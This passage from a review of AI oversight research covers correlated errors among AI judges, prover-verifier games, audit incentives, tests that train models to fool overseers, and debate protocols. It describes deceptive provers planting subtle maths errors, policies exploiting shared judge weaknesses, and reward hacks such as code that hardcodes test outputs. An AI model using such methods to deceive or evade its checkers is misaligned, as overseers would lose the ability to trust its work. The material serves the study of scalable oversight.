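$$\text{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

Adding judges reduces only the second part of the error, and $c$ does not affect how much the judges disagree. Afrin and Shihab proved that $c$ cannot be calculated from the judges' scores without further assumptions. Suppose every judge scores answers with lists 1 point too high. Accurate judges would give the same scores if lists really made answers 1 point better. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as a careful human evaluation or a hidden test, can distinguish the two cases.

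Outside evidence can also be wrong, and its errors look like errors shared by every judge. If a human evaluator scores an answer 1 point too low, the whole panel appears to have scored it 1 point too high. Afrin and Shihab suggest comparing the panel with two outside measurements that have independent errors, because the false shared error then cancels out on average. An exact test and a human evaluator would suit this better than two related language models.

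They also calculated how much a search can gain from the remaining error. In best-of-$K$ sampling, the highest mean score overstates the chosen answer's quality on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

plus any constant bias for the prompt. Here $v$ is roughly the variance of the mean error, and the bound requires extreme errors to be no more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that the shared part has a variance of 0.25 and each judge's own part has a variance of 1. With 1,000 answers, the bound is 4.2 points for one judge, 2.5 for five and 1.9 for an unlimited number. Sampling a million answers raises the last figure to 2.6.

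When a search learns from earlier scores, the bound holds only if the errors stay within the same limits conditional on the search's history. Reinforcement learning is likely to break this condition, because a policy that finds a shared error will produce more answers that trigger it.

These results help explain why disagreement has been an unreliable guide in practice. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, which found that training language reward models on comparisons chosen by ensemble disagreement worked no better than training them on comparisons chosen at random. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement indicated bad answers only when an attacker had searched for such answers.

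### How far language models' errors coincide

Panels of judges usually combine models from different developers, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure that builds on error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. For two models with equal accuracy, $\kappa$ equals the correlation $\rho$ in the calculation for two checkers. The refined measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement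 and uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions, pairing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without a reference solution. Judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen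 model 41%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions had more options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. These percentages can't be used as values of $\rho$ because they don't measure how often both models are wrong, but they show that when two judges are both wrong, they often agree.

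Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. On the first leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more. Kim and colleagues also found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, which likely explains the inflated scores. A policy trained on that judge's verdicts would earn reward for the mistakes it shares with the judge.

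Wong and colleagues found that a policy had more difficulty getting past stronger judges, but stronger judges' errors may also overlap more. Suppose two weaker judges each miss 10% of exploits with a correlation of 0.2, and two stronger ones each miss 5% with a correlation of 0.6. Both weaker judges would miss the same exploit 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the stronger pair, even though each stronger judge misses half as many exploits on its own.

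Both 2025 studies used older models and mostly multiple-choice questions, and neither trained a policy against the judges. Wong and colleagues' experiments are closer to the situation that matters for reward hacking, and in them most of what the policy learned about deceiving one judge also worked on three others.

### When a majority vote recovers the true reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) gives a condition that guarantees cross-checking will succeed. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward, but in some states the agent observes a false one. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

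If any pattern of false rewards is possible, no learning method can solve the problem. The robot might suspect the reward it gets in the shower, but the reward for baking cakes could equally be the false one. Everitt and colleagues proved that in this case every policy's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest possible loss. Even if the number of corrupt states is limited, an agent that knows some rewards are false and tries to maximise the true reward can do almost as badly as possible.

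In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the robot never gets evidence that its reading in the shower is false. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in other states, an approach they called decoupled reinforcement learning. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

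Suppose that at most $q$ states give false reports, and that all the others report the true reward of any state that can be observed from them. The agent can then learn the true reward of a state $s'$ if either of these conditions holds:

- It observes $s'$ from at least one state that the designers have made safe from corruption.
- It observes $s'$ from more than $2q$ different states.

The second condition works by majority vote. If $q$ is 2 and there are five observations, at most two are false, so at least three are true and agree, which gives them a majority. With only four observations, the vote could be tied. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides one observation per state, which is more than $2q$ only if $q$ is zero.

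If the agent can learn every state's reward in this way, and can always get from any state to any other, some policy learns all the true rewards in a finite expected time. Everitt and colleagues judged that human evaluations collected in a safe laboratory, or stories that describe many situations, could realistically meet the condition. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the agent learns mainly about states close to its current one.

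The theorem depends on how many observers an exploit can corrupt, so adding observers helps only if most of them remain reliable. In an ensemble of five reward models, a majority is right only if an exploit fools no more than two. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, lists and long summaries fooled all five. Similarly, asking one mistaken person the same question five times doesn't correct the mistake. Everitt and colleagues were considering faulty sensors, and noted that errors in the human evaluation itself probably need different assumptions.

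For agents without enough independent observations, they proposed choosing at random among many states with high observed reward instead of seeking the highest. This protects the agent if corrupt states are rare. If one state in 10,000 is corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can stay wherever it likes, then with the best cut-off for what counts as high, it loses at most about 2% of the maximum reward on average. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward may lose nearly all of it. The robot in the shower would be unlikely to pick the shower from many rewarding activities, but it would also be unlikely to pick the best one.

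## Training a solver against a checker with a different objective

The reward models in an ensemble share mistakes partly because they all have the same task. Amodei and colleagues also suggested building a system from parts with different objectives. In the office example, a second robot could earn reward for each mess it can show the first missed, so the first would gain nothing by closing its eyes. But the second robot might make messes and blame the first, or stop looking once the office is usually clean. The arrangement works only if each robot's reward gives it a reason to do its part.

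### A prover that always argues for "yes"

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, studied the simplest case, a question with the answer yes or no. A powerful but untrusted model, the prover, sends a message about the question. A weaker but trusted model, the verifier, reads the message and gives the answer. If $p$ is the verifier's probability of answering yes, the two models minimise these losses:

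$$L_{\text{prover}} = -\log p, \qquad L_{\text{verifier}} = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if the true answer is yes} \\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if it is no} \end{cases}$$

The prover's objective is to get the verifier to answer yes, whether or not that is correct, while the verifier's objective is to answer correctly. These objectives agree when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no. The verifier can therefore rely on the prover's messages only to the extent that it can check them.

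Anil and colleagues wanted the verifier's rule to have two properties borrowed from the theory of mathematical proofs. The rule is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince the verifier when the answer is no.

Whether the game leads to a complete and sound verification rule depends on who moves first. If the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier can adapt to it and use any information in the messages to reject false claims, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits to a rule first, before it sees the question, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound rules. A verifier with an exploitable rule could do better by switching to a sound one, because the prover would respond with correct proofs. If both choose at the same time, a sound rule is still an equilibrium,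 but so is ignoring the prover.

In one experiment, each image was a grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus, and the verifier had to determine the colour of the plus. The verifier could look at only a small part of the grid, while the prover saw all of it and always argued for the same colour. The prover learned to send the location of the plus when the plus was that colour, and the location of the most convincing patch when it wasn't. The verifier learned to look at the location it was sent and decide for itself.

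A verifier could reach high accuracy during training without checking anything, by learning to recognise some habit the prover shows when arguing for a false claim. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier, trained the prover further, and also used an optimiser to search directly for convincing messages. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected all or nearly all false ones. A verifier trained with a purely helpful prover accepted every false claim too.

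### Helpful and deceptive solutions to maths problems

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family solving school maths problems. The prover had to find the answer as well as argue for it. They prompted it to be helpful half the time, and the other half to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer. The verifier was a much smaller language model that scored each solution.

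OpenAI's researchers were trying to fix a side effect of ordinary training, in which they rewarded the prover only for correct answers. The prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. The researchers reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

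The game ran in rounds:

1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The solutions come from the starting model and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. Freeze the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning in both roles, on different problems from those the verifier learned from.
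3. Add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data, then return both models to their starting weights for the next round.

The prover's reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of other solutions to the same problem in the same role. The table gives the reward for an above-average score of 0.8 and for any score at or below the average.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the deceptive role |
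|---|---|---|
| Correct, $V' = 0.8$ | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect, $V' = 0.8$ | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct or incorrect, $V' \le 0$ | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses reward for a convincing mistake, but would gain reward for it if trained on human approval alone. The deceptive prover earns reward for the same mistake, and its solutions are used to train the next verifier.

In the early rounds, the deceptive solutions often contained several obvious errors. One from the fourth round made only a single mistake. The problem was about two flatmates sharing the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and charged each flatmate $100 instead of $75. The deceptive prover needed more training steps in each successive round to find wrong solutions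 that scored as highly as correct ones, so the verifier was becoming harder to fool.

Two other rewards worked less well. The first gave the prover the verifier's score if the solution was correct or incorrect as its role required, and −2 otherwise. This follows the theory more closely, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and deceptive solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without finding the mistake. With this reward, a very small classifier could separate the two kinds of solution throughout training. With the reward in the table, the same kind of classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to guessing in the last. Discriminators have a similar weakness when irrelevant details separate human examples from the policy's outputs.

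The second alternative gave the prover no role and rewarded it only for a high score. Retraining the verifier on the resulting mistakes made it somewhat more robust, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. That comparison comes from a flawed pilot study, so it is weak evidence that the deceptive role is necessary.

### Whether people could check the solutions

In the main study, Kirchner and colleagues collected about 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The contractors became more accurate and faster as the helpful prover went through more rounds. By the end, they could judge its solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, which solved far fewer problems.

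The prover had not been trained on these people's judgements. Even so, solutions that a small language model could check were also easier for people to check, at least in school maths, where solutions follow a fairly standard form.

There is less evidence about solutions designed to deceive. In the pilot study, ten people had a minute to check each solution, and their accuracy on deceptive solutions fell from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the decline is real, the game trains a prover that is better at misleading people as well as one whose solutions are easier to check. Both provers are the same language model with different prompts, so a developer would have to prevent anyone from switching it to the deceptive role. The deceptive solutions could still be useful for training critics.

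The gain in clarity came with a loss of accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report an accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correct answers.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, and a translator to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check. In its helpful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong, but it loses reward for making a wrong answer more convincing than average. In its deceptive role, it argues for a wrong answer.

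| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only on correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained for both | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. The comparison with a single prover may exaggerate the benefit, because that prover could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say could also have lowered its accuracy. They did not test the solutions on people either. The translations became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging but doesn't show that people would find more mistakes in them.

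A translation also doesn't have to describe how the solver reached its answer. It argues that the answer is right, which is enough to check a maths problem but not to detect whether the solver used a forbidden shortcut. But the division keeps the solver's own reasoning out of the verifier's reward, so training doesn't reward the solver for making that reasoning look better than it is.

### The need for known answers

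Both versions depend on a set of problems with known answers. Developers need these answers to train the verifier to recognize correct solutions and to decide whether the prover has done what its role required. The game therefore can't replace a missing true reward. Developers who have the answers can already reward correct solutions directly, so the game's main benefits are a model whose work is easier to check and a verifier that is harder to fool.

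Solvers trained this way could be valuable on problems without an answer key if their habits carry over to new subjects. A model that learned to write checkable proofs in maths, for example, might also write checkable arguments elsewhere. Kirchner and colleagues hope this will happen, especially after training on many subjects, but they used a single set of maths problems and did not test whether it does. Some judgements are also hard to support with any argument. For example, people recognise faces easily but can rarely explain how.

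### How strong the verifier has to be

The verifiers in these games are weaker than the provers, whereas Amodei and colleagues wanted a checker more powerful than the agent it checks. Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's pretraining compute as a fraction of the prover's.

| Verifier's share of the prover's computation | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and unclear solutions |
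| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improves and the deceptive one needs longer to succeed |
| Equal | Accurate provers, but unclear solutions and a verifier that does not become more robust |

The smallest verifier's failure is easy to understand, because a model can't check maths it can't follow. One prover trained with it filled a solution with phrases such as "let us introduce some useful notations" and gave a girl's age in dollars. The largest verifier's failure is more surprising. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a deceptive prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure.

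Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, separate attackers trained only to deceive found no exploits within 8,000 training steps in a verifier 1/100 the prover's size. Two of the three kinds of attack still succeeded against a verifier 1/1,000 the prover's size until the fifth round. The attacks were limited, and testing a verifier against any list of attacks cannot prove that it is sound against every possible prover.

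These results suggest that a checker can be much weaker than the policy if the policy has an incentive to make its work easy to check. But the range comes from one type of task that is easy for both models, and the verifier's training labels came from an answer key rather than its own judgement. The results therefore don't show that a person could supervise a system a hundred times more capable when nobody knows the right answer.

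### Why a checker stops checking

In Kirchner's game, checking uses none of the verifier's resources, and half the solutions in the training data are always incorrect. In practice, each check may take computation or human time, and the mistakes the checker is looking for may become rare. Economists study this situation as an inspection game.

Suppose that a solver earns 1 for a hack that nobody detects, −1 for one that the checker catches, and 0.4 for honest work. Each check costs the checker 1, and each catch pays it 10. For now, a check always finds a hack. If the checker checks with probability $q$, the solver's average reward for hacking is

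$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-1) = 1-2q$$

The solver's average payoff from hacking equals the 0.4 it earns for honest work when the probability of a check is $q = 0.3$. If the solver hacks with probability $h$, the checker earns $10h - 1$ on average by checking and 0 by not checking. These are equal when $h = 0.1$. In equilibrium, the checker therefore checks 30% of the time and the solver hacks 10% of the time.

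No other combination of hacking and checking lasts. If the checker always checked, the solver would stop hacking. Each check would then lower the checker's reward by 1 and catch nothing, so the checker would do better to stop, and hacking would again increase the solver's reward. A checker rewarded only for catching hacks has a reason to keep checking only if the solver still hacks sometimes.

Counterintuitively, the amount of hacking at equilibrium depends on the checker's rewards and not on the solver's. If the solver's penalty for a caught hack is 3 instead of 1, hacking earns $1-4q$, and the solver is indifferent at $q = 0.15$. The checker then checks half as often, but the solver still hacks 10% of the time, so the share of answers with an undetected hack rises from 7% to 8.5%. To reduce hacking to 1%, the developers could instead raise the checker's reward for a catch to 100 or lower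 its penalty for each check to 0.1.

If a check detects a hack only half the time, the checker has to check 60% of answers to deter the solver, and the solver hacks 20% of the time. If a check detects a hack less than 30% of the time, the solver earns more by hacking than by not hacking, even when the checker checks every answer.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derived the general form of this equilibrium. They assume that the solver gains an extra $\Omega$ from misbehaving, for instance because earlier training rewarded answers that were persuasive but wrong. The developers give the solver $r_A$ for good behaviour and $r_M$ for misbehaviour that the checker, here called the auditor, catches. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for a catch, pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each audit, and loses a further $r_{\text{fp}}$ when it audits an answer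 that was fine. Then

$$P(\text{audit}) = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}, \qquad P(\text{good behaviour}) = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}$$

In the example, $\Omega = 0.6$, $r_A = 0.4$ and $r_M = -1.6$, which gives an audit rate of 0.6/2, or 30%. With no penalty for false positives, the rate of good behaviour is 9/10. A penalty of 2 lowers it to 9/12, so the solver misbehaves 25% of the time instead of 10%. The penalty makes the auditor less inclined to audit, and the solver exploits this.

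The solver and the auditor change gradually during training and may not settle at the equilibrium. In the example, training makes the auditor check less when the solver hacks less than 10% of the time, and it makes the solver hack more once the auditor checks less than 30% of the time. Developers would prefer a solver that behaves well without audits, but this is not an equilibrium as long as the solver gains anything from misbehaving. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training to keep the two models close to that preferred combination.

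Kirchner's game instead avoids the problem by continuing to reward the deceptive prover for mistakes that fool the verifier. The verifier therefore always has mistakes to catch, even when the helpful prover makes few.

### One model writes programs and another tests them

In programming, a checker can show that a program is wrong by writing a test that the program fails. Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver writes a Python program or declines to answer. The auditor sees the problem and the program, and either writes a single test meant to break the program or lets it pass.

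An auditor that earned reward for every failed test could win by writing invalid tests, such as one that requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. To prevent this, the software runs the program on the benchmark's own tests, and those decide whether the program is correct. If the auditor flags a correct program, the outcome counts as a false positive. Each outcome has a value for the developers:

| Program | Auditor's response | Value |
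|---|---|---|
| Correct | Lets it pass | 1.0 |
| Incorrect | Catches it | 0.5 |
| None, because the solver declined | – | 0.1 |
| Correct | Flags it wrongly | −0.3 |
| Incorrect | Lets it pass | −1.0 |

This rule seems to let an auditor earn credit for guessing that a program is wrong without finding the bug. If the program is incorrect, even an invalid test can make it fail, and the published procedure does not mention checking the auditor's test against a correct solution. Running each new test on a correct program first would prevent this where such a program exists. Faulty tests made the same precaution necessary in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*.

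A controller uses the values in the table to choose the rewards for training. Agarwal and colleagues prepared eight reward profiles, each of which sets the solver's and the auditor's rewards for the possible outcomes. In each of 80 rounds, the controller picks a profile, trains the solver with the auditor frozen, and then trains the auditor with the solver frozen. It measures the average value of the outcomes on separate problems and uses the result to choose the next profile. The controller favours profiles that have recently worked well but sometimes tries those it has less data on, because the best profile can change as the models do.

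At the start of training, the solver submitted an incorrect program in 61.9% of all attempts on the validation problems. The table shows the rates at the end.

| Training | Incorrect programs submitted |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default profile | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing profiles | 28.6% |

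Adding an auditor made almost no difference while the rewards stayed fixed. With changing rewards, the rate fell by about half, partly because the solver declined more often. The programs it did submit were also more likely to be correct.

On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted incorrect programs 56.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the solver trained with the fixed reward for correctness. But the solver trained with changing rewards also solved fewer problems, and it declined so often that, by the developers' own values, it did worse than the model with no additional training. Agarwal and colleagues blame a mismatch in difficulty between the new problems and the training problems. When they rewarded a solver trained alone for declining, it ended up declining nearly every problem.

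Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The auditor's answers and the additional tests also require extra computation, so runs with the same number of training steps did not use the same amount of computation. The experiment counted incorrect programs, not deliberate exploits. Tests may not be the best way to catch exploits, since Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests improved only slightly on a language-model judge at detecting reward hacking in programming.

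The table of values assigns 0.5 to an incorrect program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 to declining, although Agarwal and colleagues say that they prefer a solver that declines to one that submits an incorrect program. If the solver always wrote obviously broken code and the auditor always flagged it, the pair would score 0.5 on every problem. The falling number of incorrect programs suggests that this did not happen, but the controller would have favoured any profile that led to it.

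### Training a model to fool its overseer

A checker can look reliable because the policy has not yet found its weaknesses. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) tests for this by training a model to win its overseer's approval and the disapproval of another, more reliable overseer, called the reference. If the model still does the task well, the first overseer is probably hard to exploit. The attacker in Adv-RM has a similar objective, but in this test the reference is known to be right, and the test covers the overseer's whole procedure for reaching a verdict.

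With $R_o$ for the overseer's reward, $R_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference's and $\alpha$ for the strength of the incentive, a simple reward of this kind is

$$R = R_o + \alpha\,(R_o - R_{\text{ref}})$$

When the two overseers agree, the last term is zero and the reward is the ordinary one. With $\alpha = 0.75$, an answer that both score at 4 gets a reward of 4, while an answer that the overseer scores at 4 and the reference scores at 2 gets 5.5.

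The task came from the party game Codenames. A 7-billion-parameter language model saw six good words and four bad ones and had to give a one-word clue. A simple program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped when it reached a bad word. The true score was the number of good words guessed before the first bad one.

The researchers could calculate this score exactly, so they built overseers with known flaws. A negligent overseer ignored two of the bad words. A biased one looked at all four but treated two of them as half as similar to the clue as they really were. The researchers also tried two ways to help an overseer. In one, the model had to list the words its clue was meant to suggest, and the overseer only decided whether the program would guess them all. In the other, they trained a second model, the critic, to point out bad words that would come before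 a listed word.

| Type of oversight | Flaw | True score, without → with incentive | Overseer's accuracy, without → with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | None | 3.29 → 3.29 | 100% → 100% |
| Direct scoring | Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
| Direct scoring | Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| List of words | Negligent | 2.70 → 2.35 | 71% → 67% |
| List of words | Biased | 2.76 → 2.38 | 71% → 65% |
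| List and critic | Negligent | 2.95 → 2.87 | 91% → 91% |
| List and critic | Biased | 2.60 → 2.40 | 72% → 65% |

Without the incentive, the model's true score was about half a point lower with the negligent overseer that scored clues directly than with a flawless overseer. With the incentive, the loss was three times as large, so ordinary training had revealed only part of the weakness. The overseer's own scores would barely have shown the problem, since their average fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. With a milder flaw and half the incentive, the true score fell by about 0.65 while the overseer's score fell by about 0.05.

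The critic almost eliminated the damage from negligence, because the overseer no longer had to look for bad words itself. It did much less against bias, because a biased overseer still misjudges the similarity of a bad word after the critic has pointed it out. Helping an overseer find the relevant facts therefore does not correct how it weighs them.

The critic also reduced the overseer's work. With flawless overseers, direct scoring took about nine word comparisons per clue, the list between four and five, and the critic just over two. But each training step with a critic needed about twice as much computation as one with only the list, because two models were learning.

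The test's result also depends on how well the model searches for exploits. The researchers compared the trained model with a program that sampled eight clues and chose the one with the highest reward. Under the negligent overseer with direct scoring, the incentive lowered this program's true score from 2.16 to 1.12, well below the trained model's 1.73.

The test also needs a reference overseer better than the one being tested, just as the prover-verifier games need an answer key. Developers can run the test on tasks they already know how to judge, but they have to argue separately that the overseer's flaws would be the same on harder tasks.

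A reader commenting on *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* pointed out that Codenames is an unusually favourable setting for critics. The strongest objection names the bad word closest to the clue, and the true score depends on that word, so a critic can't make a good clue look worse than it is. But in an argument about a complicated question, a critic may raise a persuasive objection that the other side can't easily refute, even when the answer is correct.

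## Debate, and whether agents keep opposing each other

In an open-ended argument, a critic can raise a false objection that sounds convincing, so the agent it criticises needs a chance to reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. If a win earns 1 and a loss −1, the two rewards always sum to zero, so an agent can gain only what its opponent loses.

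### How an argument becomes a reward

In the simplest version of debate, both agents answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie. In a common variant, a solver agent gives an answer and a critic agent argues against it.

Suppose the solver has to write a program that sorts lists, but its program only stores the correct outputs for the three lists in the tests and returns every other list unchanged. A reward based on those tests would count this exploit as a success. In a debate, the critic tells the judge that the program does not sort and will return 3, 1, 2 unchanged. The solver replies that the program passes every test. The judge runs the program on the critic's list, sees that the output is unsorted, and awards the critic the win. The judge didn't have to read the program or think of the right test.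 If the solver had written a real sorting program, the same check would have shown that the critic was wrong.

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, an agent does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would win by exposing a lie. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

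A short debate could settle a question far too large for the judge to answer alone, such as how many primes there are in a range of about a million numbers. The first debater gives a total for the range and for each half. If the halves add up to the overall total but that total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and the second debater points to it. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 splits a single number is left, so the judge has only added pairs of totals and checked whether one number is prime.

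In theory, a debate between perfect debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only short calculations. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one agent's answer without an opponent can handle only problems whose solutions have a short proof.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image and recognised 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. Two programs that saw the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, one to support the correct digit and the other to support a wrong one. The judge sided with the honest program on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to name its digit in advance. The programs could only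 select pixels, not misreport them, whereas a debater using words can make false claims.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, the second debater has to know which half is wrong. But a debater may know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. Barnes and Christiano identified this difficulty, called the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes their experiments, in which people debated mostly simple but counterintuitive physics questions.

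*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a debater who claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Suppose the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. If exactly one of these claims is false, the honest debater can only guess which. Its chance of guessing correctly through ten such splits is one in $4^{10}$, or about one in a million. If it guesses wrong at any split, the debate ends on a true statement and the dishonest debater wins.

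An earlier design, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), lets the honest side win with a manageable amount of computation, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, they would have to document how and why every part works.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the argument short and instead changes what the second debater has to do:

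1. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities that the subclaims are true.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too low or too high, and divides that subclaim further.
4. In the last round, a human judges the claim that remains.

The prover's reward in the last round is

$$r = a\,(o - \hat p)$$

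where $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability and $o$ is 1 if the human finds the claim true and 0 if not. The prover sets $a$ to 1 if it says the probability is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The estimator receives $-r$. Earlier rounds use the same kind of reward, but they compare the estimator's probability for a claim with what its own probabilities for the subclaims imply. The prover also earns a small opening reward that depends on how well the estimator's first guess agrees with its answer.

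In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the four claims a probability of 75%. Suppose the prover picks one and says the probability is too low. The prover gains 0.25 if the claim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 if it is false. Its average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw earns the prover nothing unless it knows where the flaw is. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with somewhat more computation than the prover can choose probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth.

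This makes the honest prover's task harder, because the estimator can also express doubt about every step of a correct argument. The method therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a $\rho$ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can overturn it. If two thirds of 100 studies support a drug, the conclusion that most studies support it has a $\rho$ of only about 4. If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects correct answers along with false ones.

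With $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$. For $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, this is 1/4,096, although the prover can gain or lose up to 1 in the last round of a single debate. An advantage this small would be hard to detect in training. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper to correct an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

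They ran no experiments. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists testing such a protocol on existing language models as an open task. It also reports that positive results from debates longer than two turns have been hard to obtain, even with the most capable models.

### Training a solver and a critic

The most direct evidence about reward hacking comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model's verdicts supply the reward. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights were frozen.

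In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played the critic, under a different prompt. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Their rewards summed to 1, which creates the same incentives as rewards that sum to zero. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results and to train a third model for comparison.

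| Reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

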